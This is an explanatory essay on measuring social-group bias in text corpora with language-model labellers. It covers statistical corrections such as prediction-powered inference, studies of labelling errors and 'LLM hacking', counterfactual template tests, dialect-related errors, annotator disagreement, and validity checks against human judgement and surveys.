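Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a correction that doesn't require the model's error rates. For a share, it has four steps:

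1. The model labels every passage about a group.
2. The researcher draws a random sample of those passages, and people label them.
3. The researcher subtracts the model's negative share in the sample from the human one.
4. The researcher adds the difference to the model's negative share in the whole corpus.

Suppose people label 500 passages about group B and find 100 negative (20.0%), while the model finds 133 (26.6%). The model's rate is 6.6 points too high, so the estimate for the corpus is 26.6% − 6.6% = 20.0%. For group A, the model might find 105 negative passages where people find 100, which gives an estimate of 21.0% − 1.0% = 20.0%. Estimates from real samples would not be this exact, but they would be right on average.

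The correction works however biased the model is, because the sample reveals the net effect of the model's errors. The method assumes that the reference passages are a random sample of the passages about that group, and that people label them correctly. It also assumes that the model was not trained on those labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that a model seems more accurate on passages it was trained on than on new ones, which makes the margin of error too narrow. A team that fine-tunes a classifier on 500 human labels therefore needs a separate set for the correction.

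A poor model can add more noise than information. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adding a weight, λ:

estimate = human share in sample + λ × (model's share in corpus − model's share in sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The method chooses λ from the data, and λ is larger when the model's labels match the human ones more closely. In Fiedler's biology comparison, this version was the only one that showed Gemma to be more accurate. However, it put the advantage at about 14 points when the true figure was 4.8, and most of its intervals did not contain the true figure.

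### Design-based supervised learning

Researchers often want to know more than the share of negative posts about each group. They may ask whether posts about Muslims are more negative than posts about Christians after allowing for the year and the forum, which calls for a regression. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) presents design-based supervised learning, a method that corrects regression estimates for labelling errors.

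The researcher first decides how likely each passage is to go to human annotators. The probabilities may differ, so one can check more passages about a small group or more of those the model flagged. The researcher then trains a second, simpler model to predict the human label from the language model's label and other facts about the passage, always making the predictions for passages that this simpler model didn't train on. Each passage then gets a corrected label:

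corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / sampling probability

For an unchecked passage, the second term is zero. Suppose the researcher checks 1% of the passages, and one with a prediction of 0.30 turns out to be negative, which counts as 1. Its corrected label is 0.30 + 0.70 / 0.01 = 70.3. This number makes no sense as a label for one passage, but the average over all passages comes out right because the checked passage represents a hundred like it. Finally, the researcher runs the regression on the corrected labels.

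The only requirement for the sampling is that every passage has a known, nonzero probability of being selected. Checking only the passages that look doubtful breaks this rule. The method also needs accurate human labels and a corpus that is complete when the sampling begins, so researchers can't apply last year's corrections to this year's posts.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on existing social science datasets, using 100 human labels each time to estimate how common each category was. The language model was Flan-UL2 (2023). The table gives errors in percentage points, and "typical error" means root mean squared error.

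| Task | Model's accuracy | Average error of the model's raw share | Raw 95% intervals that contained the truth | Typical error, human labels only | Typical error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.0 | 0.6% | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.8 | 0.0% | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech (six types) | 35.9% | 9.8 | 17.4% | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The corrected intervals contained the true share 94% to 96% of the time, as they should, even when the model was inaccurate. But an inaccurate model's labels added little. For toxicity and hate speech, the corrected estimates were hardly better than those from the 100 human labels alone.

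### How many reference labels each group needs

The next table applies the methods to groups A and B from the worked example. It assumes a random reference sample from each group and a corpus large enough that chance variation in it is negligible. The margins of error are for the gap between the groups, at the 95% level.

| Method | Margin with 200 labels per group | Labels per group for a margin of 2 points |
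|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±7.8 points | 3,070 |
| Inverting the error rates | ±7.7 points | 2,940 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.1 points | 1,840 |
| PPI++ or design-based supervised learning | ±5.4 points | 1,450 |

Inverting the error rates is barely better than ignoring the model. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* also found PPI++ more precise than inverting the error rates. The model's labels are still useful, because the best methods need about half as many human labels as a study without a model, though they still need annotators. With 200 labels per group, the narrowest margin of error is about as wide as the false gap of 5.6 points, so the researcher could hardly tell whether the observed gap was real.

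Labelling more of the corpus with the model wouldn't help. For prediction-powered inference, the uncertainty in each group's share has two parts:

variance ≈ variance of model's labels / number of passages + variance of (human − model) / number of reference labels

A larger corpus shrinks only the first part, which the table already treats as zero. Without a correction, more text makes the false gap look more certain. With 1,000 passages per group, the false gap of 5.6 points has a margin of error of about 3.7 points. With a million, the margin falls to 0.12 points, but the false gap is still 5.6 points.

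*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many reference labels to collect, and warns that researchers will collect too few if they count the model's labels as if people had made them. Kotte recommends collecting 50 to 100 reference labels, spread across the categories, before labelling a whole corpus. That would be enough to reveal a false positive rate of 60%, but not to reliably detect a difference between rates of 5% in one group and 12% in another, because with 50 non-negative passages per group, the difference has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

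Large differences between groups take fewer labels to detect. Yeste and Rosso used prediction-powered inference to compare texts from nine languages, giving each language its own correction. Methods of this type detected 86% of the differences that were significant in the expert labels, while counting the classifier's labels detected 49%. About 20 annotated documents per language were enough to beat simple counting on the clearest differences. The documents average 28 sentences, so this still requires labelling about 560 sentences per language.

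Where nobody can label that many, Yeste and Rosso suggest measuring how much the classifier shrinks gaps on other, similar comparisons and dividing the measured gap by that factor. This restores the average size of the gaps, but any single gap may still be wrong. The division would also enlarge a false gap, just as using shared error rates does.

All these corrections depend on human labels, and many researchers turned to language models because human labels were scarce. Zaghouani (2026), in *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science*, points out this circularity and considers it most severe in multilingual research. He suggests stratified samples, which set aside enough reference labels for culturally distinctive categories. The circularity is only partial, because a few thousand human labels can correct the estimates for a corpus of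 any size. But a study of 20 groups would need a reference sample for each, which at 1,450 labels per group is 29,000 labels.

### Wrong conclusions from model labels

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labelling errors change a study's conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science research, such as stance, hate speech and political ideology, and had 18 language models produce 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same significance test on the human labels and on the model's, and counted the model's result as wrong if the two results differed.

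GPT-4o had the lowest error rate. When the human labels showed no significant difference between the groups, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. With the two situations weighted equally, conclusions based on GPT-4o's labels were wrong 31% of the time. Conclusions based on the smallest models' labels were wrong 50% of the time, about the same as for random labels (53%). Even when GPT-4o found a real difference in the right direction, its estimate of the size was off by an average of 41%.

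The team calls this "LLM hacking", after p-hacking, in which a researcher keeps trying analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Most of the errors they describe can happen without bad intent, but cheating would be easy. For 94% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one of the models and prompts they tried produced a significant difference. For 68% of the real differences, at least one produced a significant difference in the opposite direction. People hold strong opinions about bias in the media and on Wikipedia, which makes cheating tempting.

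Better labelling lowered the risk of wrong conclusions, but on one task even labels with an F1 of 0.96 led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. Prompt wording accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk. Wrong conclusions were most common when a result was close to the threshold of statistical significance, so borderline findings deserve particular suspicion.

These figures don't transfer directly to web corpora. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and the datasets had at most about 10,000 texts each. With millions of passages, random variation would obscure fewer real differences between groups. False findings would probably become more common, since almost any difference in error rates between groups would produce a statistically significant result.

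Baumann and colleagues also tried 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the risk. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate of false findings was about 10%. Adding the model's labels without a correction raised it to 30–40%. Design-based supervised learning and a related method lowered it again, in the best case to near the intended 5%. But they missed real differences more often than the uncorrected combination did, by up to 60 percentage points. Across both kinds of mistake, using 1,000 human labels alone did best, leading to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time.

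This can be consistent with the calculation above, in which a model halves the number of human labels needed, because that example assumed a fairly accurate model. Average F1 scores on some of Baumann and colleagues' tasks were as low as 0.2. The extra misses also partly reflect real uncertainty, because 100 human labels cannot establish a small difference, whatever one adds to them. Missing a real difference may be the worse mistake for an auditor deciding whether to filter a training corpus, but false findings should worry someone more if they are about to announce that web text is hostile to a particular group.

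Yang and Wang reanalysed two published studies to see how much the results depend on the choice of model. One was a trial of a reading programme for American schoolchildren. The programme's estimated effect on pupils' essay scores was 0.44 when humans graded the essays, but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 across eight language models grading the same essays. The model that agreed best with the human graders on individual essays did not give the effect closest to theirs.

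The other study found that Russian state television was more likely to link officials to good economic news than to bad. Some models, including GPT-oss-120B, reproduced this finding, but Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B reversed it. GPT-oss-120B and Gemma labelled half the news items differently from each other. Yang and Wang recommend choosing the model in advance and repeating the analysis with several strong models.

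*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a stricter rule that researchers preregister their analysis for the next language model. They can't try out a model that doesn't exist yet, so it would be hard to pick one for its results. The rule would not remove a differential error that the next model shares with current ones, and researchers can detect such an error only with reference labels for each group.

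## Testing whether the labelling model treats groups alike

Creating reference labels for every group takes a lot of human work. A counterfactual test takes less and can expose some differential error before anyone labels a corpus. It changes only the group named in a text and checks whether the label changes. The researcher writes a template with a blank, such as "Her ___ neighbour is a dentist", fills the blank with one group term after another, and has the model label each version. The rest of the sentence stays the same, so a consistent change in the label must come from the group term. The researcher also knows the correct label, which is neutral here, so they can count the model's errors for each group and compare the rates.

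*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) introduced an early version of this test, the Equity Evaluation Corpus. It contains 8,640 short sentences built from eleven templates. Seven templates include an emotion word, as in "The conversation with ___ was heartbreaking", and four are neutral, as in "I saw ___ in the market". Each blank holds either a first name common among African Americans or European Americans, or one of a pair such as "my daughter" and "my son".

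Fifty teams in a competition to predict emotion in tweets scored the sentences without being told what they were for. Of the 36 entries that predicted how positive a text was, 29 gave consistently higher scores to sentences with European American names. Four did so for African American names, and three showed no significant difference. The differences were small, typically about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, although changing the gender of one word could shift a score by as much as 0.34.

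A model can pass such a test without being useful. Most of the entries that treated the groups alike were poor at predicting the emotion in real tweets, and a program that gave every sentence the same score would pass.

Language Log's *Annals of AI bias* (2023), a post on a linguistics blog, shows how arbitrary a classifier's ratings can be. It concerns a sentiment classifier that had been downloaded 3.7 million times in the previous month. The classifier rated a suggestion to go out for Indian food 86% positive, but rated suggestions to go out for barbecue, Polish food and Cantonese food more than 98% negative. A commenter found that it rated "Let's go eat cats" 94% positive. The classifier has no neutral label, so it has to label even a sentence without much feeling positive or negative, and a faint association with a single word can decide which. As the post notes, sentiment is supposed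 to mean the feeling the writer intended, and someone who suggests barbecue presumably likes it.

### Sentences that contain "White"

In the 2026 version of *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues applied the test to race by filling three sets of templates with terms for six groups: African American, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic, Pacific Islander and White.

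| Template set | Example | Correct labels | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "It was a splendid show of ___ heritage." | Positive, neutral and negative in equal numbers | 3,300 |
| NS-Prompts | "A ___ cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics." | All neutral | 48,840 |
| Regard | "___ was a pimp." | A mixture of all three | 5,555 |

The team fine-tuned eleven models, from RoBERTa to Llama 3, on sentences from film reviews and had them label all three sets. They also prompted six models to label the Amazon set without fine-tuning. Some prompts gave only the question, some added nine worked examples, and some let the model reason first.

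For each group, they calculated a gap:

gap = false positive rate for the group − mean false positive rate across the six groups

They did this separately for wrongly negative labels (positive or neutral sentences labelled negative) and for wrongly positive ones. If a model treats a group unfavourably, that group's gap is above zero for wrongly negative labels and below zero for wrongly positive ones. Suppose a model wrongly labels 20% of the sentences about White people negative, and 8% of those about each of the other five groups. The mean is 10%, so the gap is +10 percentage points for White people and −2 for each other group. Because the gaps always add up to zero, extra wrongly negative labels for one group make the others look slightly favoured.

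On the Amazon set, most of the fine-tuned models wrongly labelled sentences with "White" as negative significantly more often than average, and all of them wrongly labelled such sentences as positive less often than average. On the job descriptions, every model again wrongly labelled sentences with "White" as positive less often, but only some, such as RoBERTa and Llama 2, also wrongly labelled them as negative more often. The Regard set showed the same tendency with smaller gaps. Across models and template sets, White people had either the highest or the lowest rate of wrong negative labels 58% of the time, and either the highest or the lowest rate of wrong positive labels every time. With six groups, each would happen about 33% of the time by chance.

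Sentences about African Americans showed a similar but often weaker pattern. Both patterns also appeared in most tests with prompted models, so fine-tuning on film reviews is unlikely to be the cause.

The gap between groups varied widely by model. The rate of wrongly negative labels differed between the highest and lowest group by an average of 21 percentage points for the larger Llama 2 model, but only 2 for Llama 3. Newer models were not better in every respect, since Mistral 7B had a gap of 14 points for wrongly positive labels, close to the largest of any model. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are a poor guide to current models.

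### Unusual wording or a bad association

Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that their results reveal a real bias against white people. They suspect the cause is markedness. Writers usually don't state that someone is white, so a template that does differs from most of the text a model has trained on, and the model may handle it badly. In further tests, "heterosexual" produced a similar pattern, and so did terms for men, though less consistently. This fits the explanation, because writers usually leave these unstated too. The team presents the explanation as a conjecture. To confirm it, they would probably have to train a language model from scratch on text that names every group consistently and then repeat the tests, which they could not afford.

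A rival explanation is that the models do treat the word "white" less favourably, because of the words that appear near it. Udagawa and colleagues found it with words such as "supremacist" in Common Crawl, and a model trained on such text could learn to associate "white" with negative passages.

The direction of the errors favours this explanation. The models called sentences with "White" negative too often and positive too seldom, whereas merely strange wording should cause more mistakes of every kind. Strangeness also doesn't explain the similar pattern for African Americans, whose race writers often do mention. Both terms, however, appear in a lot of text about racism and violence. Markedness may still be the underlying cause, since it largely confines "white" to discussions of race.

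A separate experiment shows that a model's associations can affect its labels even when the wording is ordinary. Elbouanani and colleagues varied the politicians' names in sentences from real news reports, where such names would be expected. They used entropy to measure how much the labels for each sentence varied with the name. Entropy is zero when every name gets the same label, and it was above zero for all seven models in all six languages they tried. Larger models also had stronger political biases than smaller ones from the same family, so using a larger model may not solve the problem.

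Even if the rival explanation is right, the models may not treat white people worse in general. The Equity Evaluation Corpus signals race by first names, and most systems tested on it gave more favourable scores to sentences with European American names. Those systems date from 2018, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the word "White" lowers scores more than other signs that a person is white. Testing names and group terms on the same current models would easily settle this.

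### What this means for corpus scores

The two explanations support different judgements of the model, but either way, anyone using it to label a corpus has the same problem. Researchers find passages by searching for group terms, so nearly all the passages about white people contain "white" or a similar word. If that word makes a model more likely to label a neutral sentence negative, it will have the same effect in real web pages as in templates, and so increase the share of passages about white people that are labelled negative.

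Some of the 20% that Udagawa and colleagues found for white people could therefore be error. Their labels came from RoBERTa-base, one of the models that had trouble with "White" in the template tests. But they had trained it on Mixtral's labels, so its labels probably reflect Mixtral's tendencies more than its own. Kohankhaki and colleagues did not test Mixtral.

Their gaps can't simply be subtracted from a corpus score. Few people write sentences like "A White cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons", and a model's error rate on them may differ from its error rate on web text. Swapping group terms in real passages from the corpus would be more informative. Some passages would have to be excluded because the swap would make them absurd. For example, "white supremacist" has no Hispanic equivalent. Elbouanani and colleagues faced a similar problem when swapping politicians'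 names, and left out sentences that a new name would make false, such as those beginning "US President Donald Trump".

Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest two further comparisons. One is to label each text with and without the group term, for example "a CEO" and "a White CEO", which shows the effect of mentioning race at all. As they point out, "a CEO" does not refer only to white people, so it isn't a perfect baseline. The other is to replace every group term with a placeholder such as "[RACE]". A researcher could label a whole corpus this way, and the term itself could then no longer affect the labels. The rest of the passage could still indicate the group, though, and replacing a slur would remove the information it conveys.

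### Slang, emoji and sarcasm

Templates in formal prose can also miss errors that a model makes on social media posts. For *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions*, Zhou (2026) wrote 73 test items in Chinese, each a stereotype about a gender, a region or an occupation. Each item had three versions: one in formal prose, one in the style of a social media post, and one in formal prose about a different group. Six models, including Qwen3.7-Max and GPT-5.5, estimated how many people in society hold each view, from 1 (almost nobody) to 5 (almost everyone). Zhou had first tried asking how plausible the statements were, but 80% of the answers were 1 or 2, possibly because developers train models to avoid endorsing stereotypes.

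Changing the group had the largest effect. Ratings were 0.84 to 2.08 points higher for the original group than for the replacement, depending on the model. This difference could be accurate, since more people may believe that women are bad drivers than that men are, but Zhou had no survey data to check the estimates against.

Writing style also affected the ratings. About half the social media versions kept the plain meaning and added slang, emoji or a reference to some event, which lowered the rating by 0.31 to 0.69 points in five of the six models. The other half used sarcastic praise to express contempt, and their ratings fell by 0.25 to 1.56 points. Nearly every rewritten version contained emoji, so the experiment can't separate the effect of emoji from that of slang or sarcasm. When Zhou worded the question three ways for one model, the answers on 15 items correlated at only 0.18 to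 0.47, so the ratings also depended on the wording of the question.

If style can change an estimate of public opinion, it may well change a sentiment label too. People might write about one group mostly in jokes and about another mostly in news reports. The difference in style would then look like a difference in sentiment, and a test that swaps only the group term would not detect this error.

### Errors on the writer's dialect

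The tests so far concern the groups a text mentions, but a model can also make more mistakes on text written by some groups, even if the text mentions no group. These errors can affect comparisons between the groups mentioned, because people often write about their own group. If Black Americans write many of the posts about Black people, a model that misreads their dialect will misjudge how those posts describe Black people.

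Most of the evidence concerns African American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar. In "he be working", for example, "be" means that he works regularly. For *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), Dorn, Chance and colleagues collected 2.7 million tweets from Los Angeles and scored each one for features of the dialect. People then labelled the emotions in 875 of them. For tweets with many of its features, the team used only the labels of three African American annotators who speak the dialect.

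SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, made far more mistakes on the dialect. Among tweets that were not angry, it labelled 25% as angry when they had few dialect features and 60% when they had many. GPT-4o-mini made fewer mistakes overall, but on the dialect its false positive rate for anger was still 2.8 times as high and it missed joy four times as often. Adding examples or step-by-step reasoning to the prompts barely changed the prompted models' accuracy.

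Different people labelled the two kinds of tweet, which could distort these comparisons. But the dialect speakers generally found more anger than the other annotators, so relying on their labels probably made the gap in false anger look smaller. The result for joy is less certain, because the dialect speakers also found more joy, perhaps including faint cases that a model would easily miss.

Swearing accounts for some of the errors. In "I divorced his ass", the last two words mean little more than "him". Labels from the models and from annotators who did not speak the dialect followed profanity more closely than the dialect speakers' labels did. Except on love, the best models also tended to agree more with the non-speakers than with the speakers. Checking a labelling model against non-speakers' labels would therefore miss some of its errors, and corrections based on those labels would not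 remove them.

The errors may carry over into scores for whole neighbourhoods. The models tended to detect more anger in tweets from neighbourhoods with more African American residents (r = 0.27). At least some of this correlation is probably due to error, given the false positives in the annotated sample, though people there could also have had more to be angry about.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports a counterfactual test that changes a tweet's dialect but keeps its meaning. Gemini 3 Flash translated 17,479 real tweets from African American English into Standard American English and back, and six open models labelled the sentiment of every version. Because translation can change a tweet's tone, the study also calculated agreement for only those tweets where the model gave the original and the back-translation the same label and native speakers had judged the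 back-translation natural.

| Model | Same label in both dialects, all tweets | Same label in both dialects, stricter set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 87% |
| Phi-4 14B | 81% | 83% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 80% | 82% |
| Phi-3 Medium 14B | 78% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 49% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 53% |

Even in the stricter set, the label depended on the dialect for 13% to 48% of tweets. These figures probably overstate the effect of dialect, because any rewording can change a label, and the study did not compare two Standard English versions of the same tweet. For the two models at the bottom of the table, the label often changed even between two versions in African American English. The percentages also don't show whether the dialect made the labels more negative or more positive, so researchers can't use them to correct a group's score.

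The same study tried to reduce the disagreement by changing the models' activations. It calculated the average difference between a model's activations on the two versions of a text, then added that difference to the activations while the model was running. This raised Phi-4's agreement on the stricter set from 77% to 87% in a separate sample of tweets, and it worked better than changing the prompt. No model exceeded 87%. The method requires access to a model's weights.

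It is important to start from real tweets because language models write the dialect badly. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, found that a Llama model writing imitation interviews used the "be" of "he be working" less than half as often as people do in real interviews. Training may add to the errors. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on African American English than on White Mainstream English.

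Evidence from other languages is less direct. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) examines an urban variety of Dutch with many words from Sranan, Papiamento and other languages, such as "doekoe" for money. Seven models assigned words from Straattaal and Standard Dutch to one of two names, only one of which suggested a migration background. On a scale where 0 means no pattern and 1 means every choice fits the stereotype, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 and Qwen3-30B scored 0.05. In another task, six of the seven models rated Straattaal at least 40 points lower in social class than Standard Dutch on a 100-point scale. Among 83 Dutch speakers, the difference was 36 points.

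Some of these associations are accurate, since Straattaal did emerge among migrants and their neighbours, and none are labelling errors. But they suggest that a model can infer a writer's background from a few words, so hiding the group terms in a passage would not guarantee equal treatment. Oldenhof and colleagues did not ask the models for sentiment labels. If Straattaal speakers translated a few hundred of their own posts into Standard Dutch, labelling both versions would show whether the dialect also lowers the sentiment scores.

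## Checking the results against human judgement and surveys

A labelling model can treat every group alike and still measure the wrong thing. Nobody can observe the bias of a corpus directly, so researchers infer it from something they can count, such as negative labels. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a similar problem in American health systems, which used algorithms to choose patients for extra care and treated predicted costs as a measure of medical need. Black patients had cost far less than white patients with similar needs, so even accurate cost predictions would have understated their needs. Only 18% of the patients one algorithm selected were Black.

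The problem there was construct validity, because costs did not capture need. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and hold that supporting it takes several kinds of evidence.

### Testing a claim of bias

Hemmatian and colleagues found that Reddit posts about disabled people are more negative than posts about abled people. Before someone uses this gap to claim that Reddit is biased against disabled people, they should check that the score is reliable, meaning that similar inputs give similar results. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher whom a rating system gave 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although his teaching can hardly have changed that much. For Reddit, a researcher could label the same posts again with a reworded prompt, then draw a second sample from the same months. Even a stable gap could be wrong, because a method can make the same mistakes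 every time, as a word list does.

The score should also agree with other measures of the same concept (convergent validity). Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure gives a false sense of security. Two sentiment tools may share an error, so it would be better to compare the score with people's judgements of the regard expressed in a sample of posts.

Discriminant validity means that the score doesn't track some other concept more closely than it should. For example, to check a score for bias against disabled people, a researcher could also score posts about hospitals that don't mention them. If those posts are as negative as the ones that do, the original score may mostly reflect talk of illness.

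Bommasani and Liang (2022), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, put their own bias measures through eight tests of this kind. They argue that bias is always relative to a reference, meaning a statement of what unbiased text would look like. With two groups, their measure is

bias = |share of group 1 − reference share 1| + |share of group 2 − reference share 2|

Suppose that, of the passages that associate nurses with a gender, 85% associate them with women. Compared with an equal split, the bias is |0.85 − 0.5| + |0.15 − 0.5| = 0.70. If the reference is instead the share of real nurses who are women, and that share is 88%, the bias is only 0.06 and the text slightly underrepresents women. Anyone making the claim about Reddit likewise has to say whether unbiased posts would have equal tone overall or only when they are about the same subject.

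To test whether their measure could predict something outside the text, Bommasani and Liang compared gender bias in word embeddings with the share of women in 104 American professions. The rank correlation was 0.42 for 2010. When they compared changes over the twentieth century, one earlier measure correlated negatively with the employment data (−0.65 for gender and −0.90 for race). That measure added a word's similarities to "man" and "woman" instead of subtracting one from the other, so a profession equally close to both could score as heavily biased.

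A poorly validated measure can mislead anyone trying to remove bias. Bommasani and Liang checked eight attempts to "debias" embeddings. All eight reduced bias on the measure they targeted, but only one reduced it on Bommasani and Liang's measure. An auditor who filters a corpus until a poorly validated score improves could be misled in the same way.

### How much people agree

People often disagree about sentiment, although most studies treat human labels as the standard. For *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016), 83 native speakers labelled 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages as negative, neutral or positive. The team had about 15% of the tweets labelled twice and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Their version gives more weight to disagreements between positive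 and negative than to those involving neutral. Alpha was 0.61 for English, 0.57 for Polish, 0.49 for Slovenian and 0.34 for German.

Annotators also don't always label the same tweet the same way twice. Two annotators labelled over 90% of the German tweets. On repeated tweets, one matched their own earlier labels with an alpha of 0.76 and the other with an alpha of only 0.59. Emotions may be even harder to label consistently. In Dorn and colleagues' study of tweets from Los Angeles, the average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.32.

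Random disagreement does limited harm to a comparison between groups because it mostly averages out over many passages, but disagreement that depends on who is labelling does not average out. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members of the group a text targets with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, but rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did. *ModelCitizens* suggests that Americans may be more sensitive to harm against the first three groups.

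The choice of annotators can therefore create a gap between groups. Suppose Black and Asian annotators each find 20% of the posts about their own group toxic, while outsiders find 25% of the posts about Black people and 15% of those about Asian people toxic. A study using the outsiders' labels would report a gap of ten percentage points where the members see none. Correcting a model with those labels would reproduce the gap.

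Readers usually can't check whether annotators' backgrounds affected the labels. According to *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, more than half of the datasets (78) report no demographic information about their annotators, and only three report political leanings. In 48 datasets, a simple majority vote decides the label, which hides a minority's judgement even when its members agree with one another.

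### Whose judgement to use

Whose judgement should be the standard depends on the claim. If the claim is that a corpus contains text that demeans Muslims, Muslims' judgement of what demeans them should count for more than a general sample's. If the claim is that the text would give the public a poor impression of Muslims, a general sample is better. If the claim is about what a writer meant, the annotators should know the writer's dialect and community, whichever group the post describes.

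Regard is a partial exception, because Sheng and colleagues gave their annotators rules for it. An annotator who scores regard lower because the person described was murdered has broken one of those rules, whatever the annotator's background. *Web(er) of Hate* draws a similar distinction. A single label makes sense when annotators apply a shared definition, but not when the study is meant to record how their judgements differ.

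Members of the group do not always agree on labels either. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that comparing insiders with outsiders hides differences among the insiders, who may disagree about slurs that some of them have reclaimed. A study can report insiders' and outsiders' labels separately, along with the spread within each set. If a sentiment gap between two social groups appears in both sets, it matters little which set is used as the standard.

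### Asking a model to answer as a member of a group

Recruiting annotators from every group is expensive, so some researchers prompt a model to label text as, for example, a Black woman would. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this on 23 open-weight models. The models rated the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments on five-point scales. The team compared the probability a model gave each rating with the ratings that real annotators had chosen:

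similarity = 1 − (average number of steps the ratings must move to match) / 4

With no identity in the prompt, the models' ratings were generally closest to those of white, college-educated annotators. Adding an identity had almost no effect on average for instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, but it moved their ratings closer to those of white annotators and further from those of Black annotators. On offensiveness, asking a model to answer as a Black annotator reduced its similarity to Black annotators by 0.074, equivalent to moving about 30% of the ratings one step in the wrong direction.

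The models seem to have followed a stereotype about who takes offence. Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, on a scale from 0 to 1, but asking the models for a Black person's view raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost the same as everyone else's, yet asking for a woman's view raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Larger models matched people better overall, but asking them for a group's view helped no more than it did with smaller models.

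Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, combined the model's labels with a few human ones to estimate a separate average rating for each group of annotators, instead of one "true" rating. Ratings can differ widely between groups. In their data, younger annotators mostly found the comment "Women's studies is dumb though, stop defending your degree?" highly offensive, while most annotators aged 50 or over gave it the lowest rating.

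The team tried prediction-powered inference and an adaptive version that uses more human labels from the groups the model predicts least accurately. Each method used 200 of the 1,000 human ratings. The table shows how many percentage points the estimates for offensiveness were from the averages of all 1,000 ratings.

| Method | Mean error across three age groups | Error for ages 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
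| GPT-5.2, plain prompt | 20.1 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5.2, told the annotator's identity | 19.7 | 28.4 |
| GPT-5.2, with examples | 14.2 | 24.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Adaptive version | 6.0 | 5.2 |

Human labels made far more difference than any prompt. The adaptive version was slightly better for the oldest group but worse on average, so a random sample would do for most studies of offensiveness. GPT-5.2's errors were much smaller to begin with on politeness, and there the adaptive version had a larger advantage for people over 50 (11.2 points against 13.6).

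Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, argue more optimistically that models can predict a group's average judgement better than human annotators can, including members of that group, partly because models' answers vary less. This is compatible with the other results. Suppose ratings within a group have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and a model always rates 0.5 points too high. The model's error is smaller than a typical annotator's, but the average of six annotators has a typical error of 1.2 / √6 = 0.49, about the same as the model's. Adding more annotators reduces the error further, while running the model again does not. The model's consistent error matters most in a corpus study, which needs averages over many passages.

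### Reddit and Gallup on same-sex marriage

Surveys can be used to check the results without anyone labelling text. Hemmatian and colleagues compared the tone of Reddit comments about sexuality with Gallup's polls on whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages. They sampled 500 comments from nearly every month from 2007 to 2023, scored them with three sentiment tools and averaged the scores by year. Gallup's trend tables (2023, 2024) show that support fell from 46% in 2007 to 40% in 2008, then rose to 71% by 2023. Yearly tone and support correlated at r = .71 (95% interval .35 to .89).

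This is less impressive than it sounds, because any two series that rise over the same period will correlate. If they share nothing but a steady trend, then

correlation between the series = (correlation of tone with the year) × (correlation of support with the year)

Gallup's 17 May readings correlate with the calendar year at .96. If tone correlated with the year at only .74, the shared trend alone would produce the reported correlation of .71 (.74 × .96). An unrelated measure that rose steadily over the same period, such as the price of a postage stamp, would probably correlate with Gallup's readings about as well.

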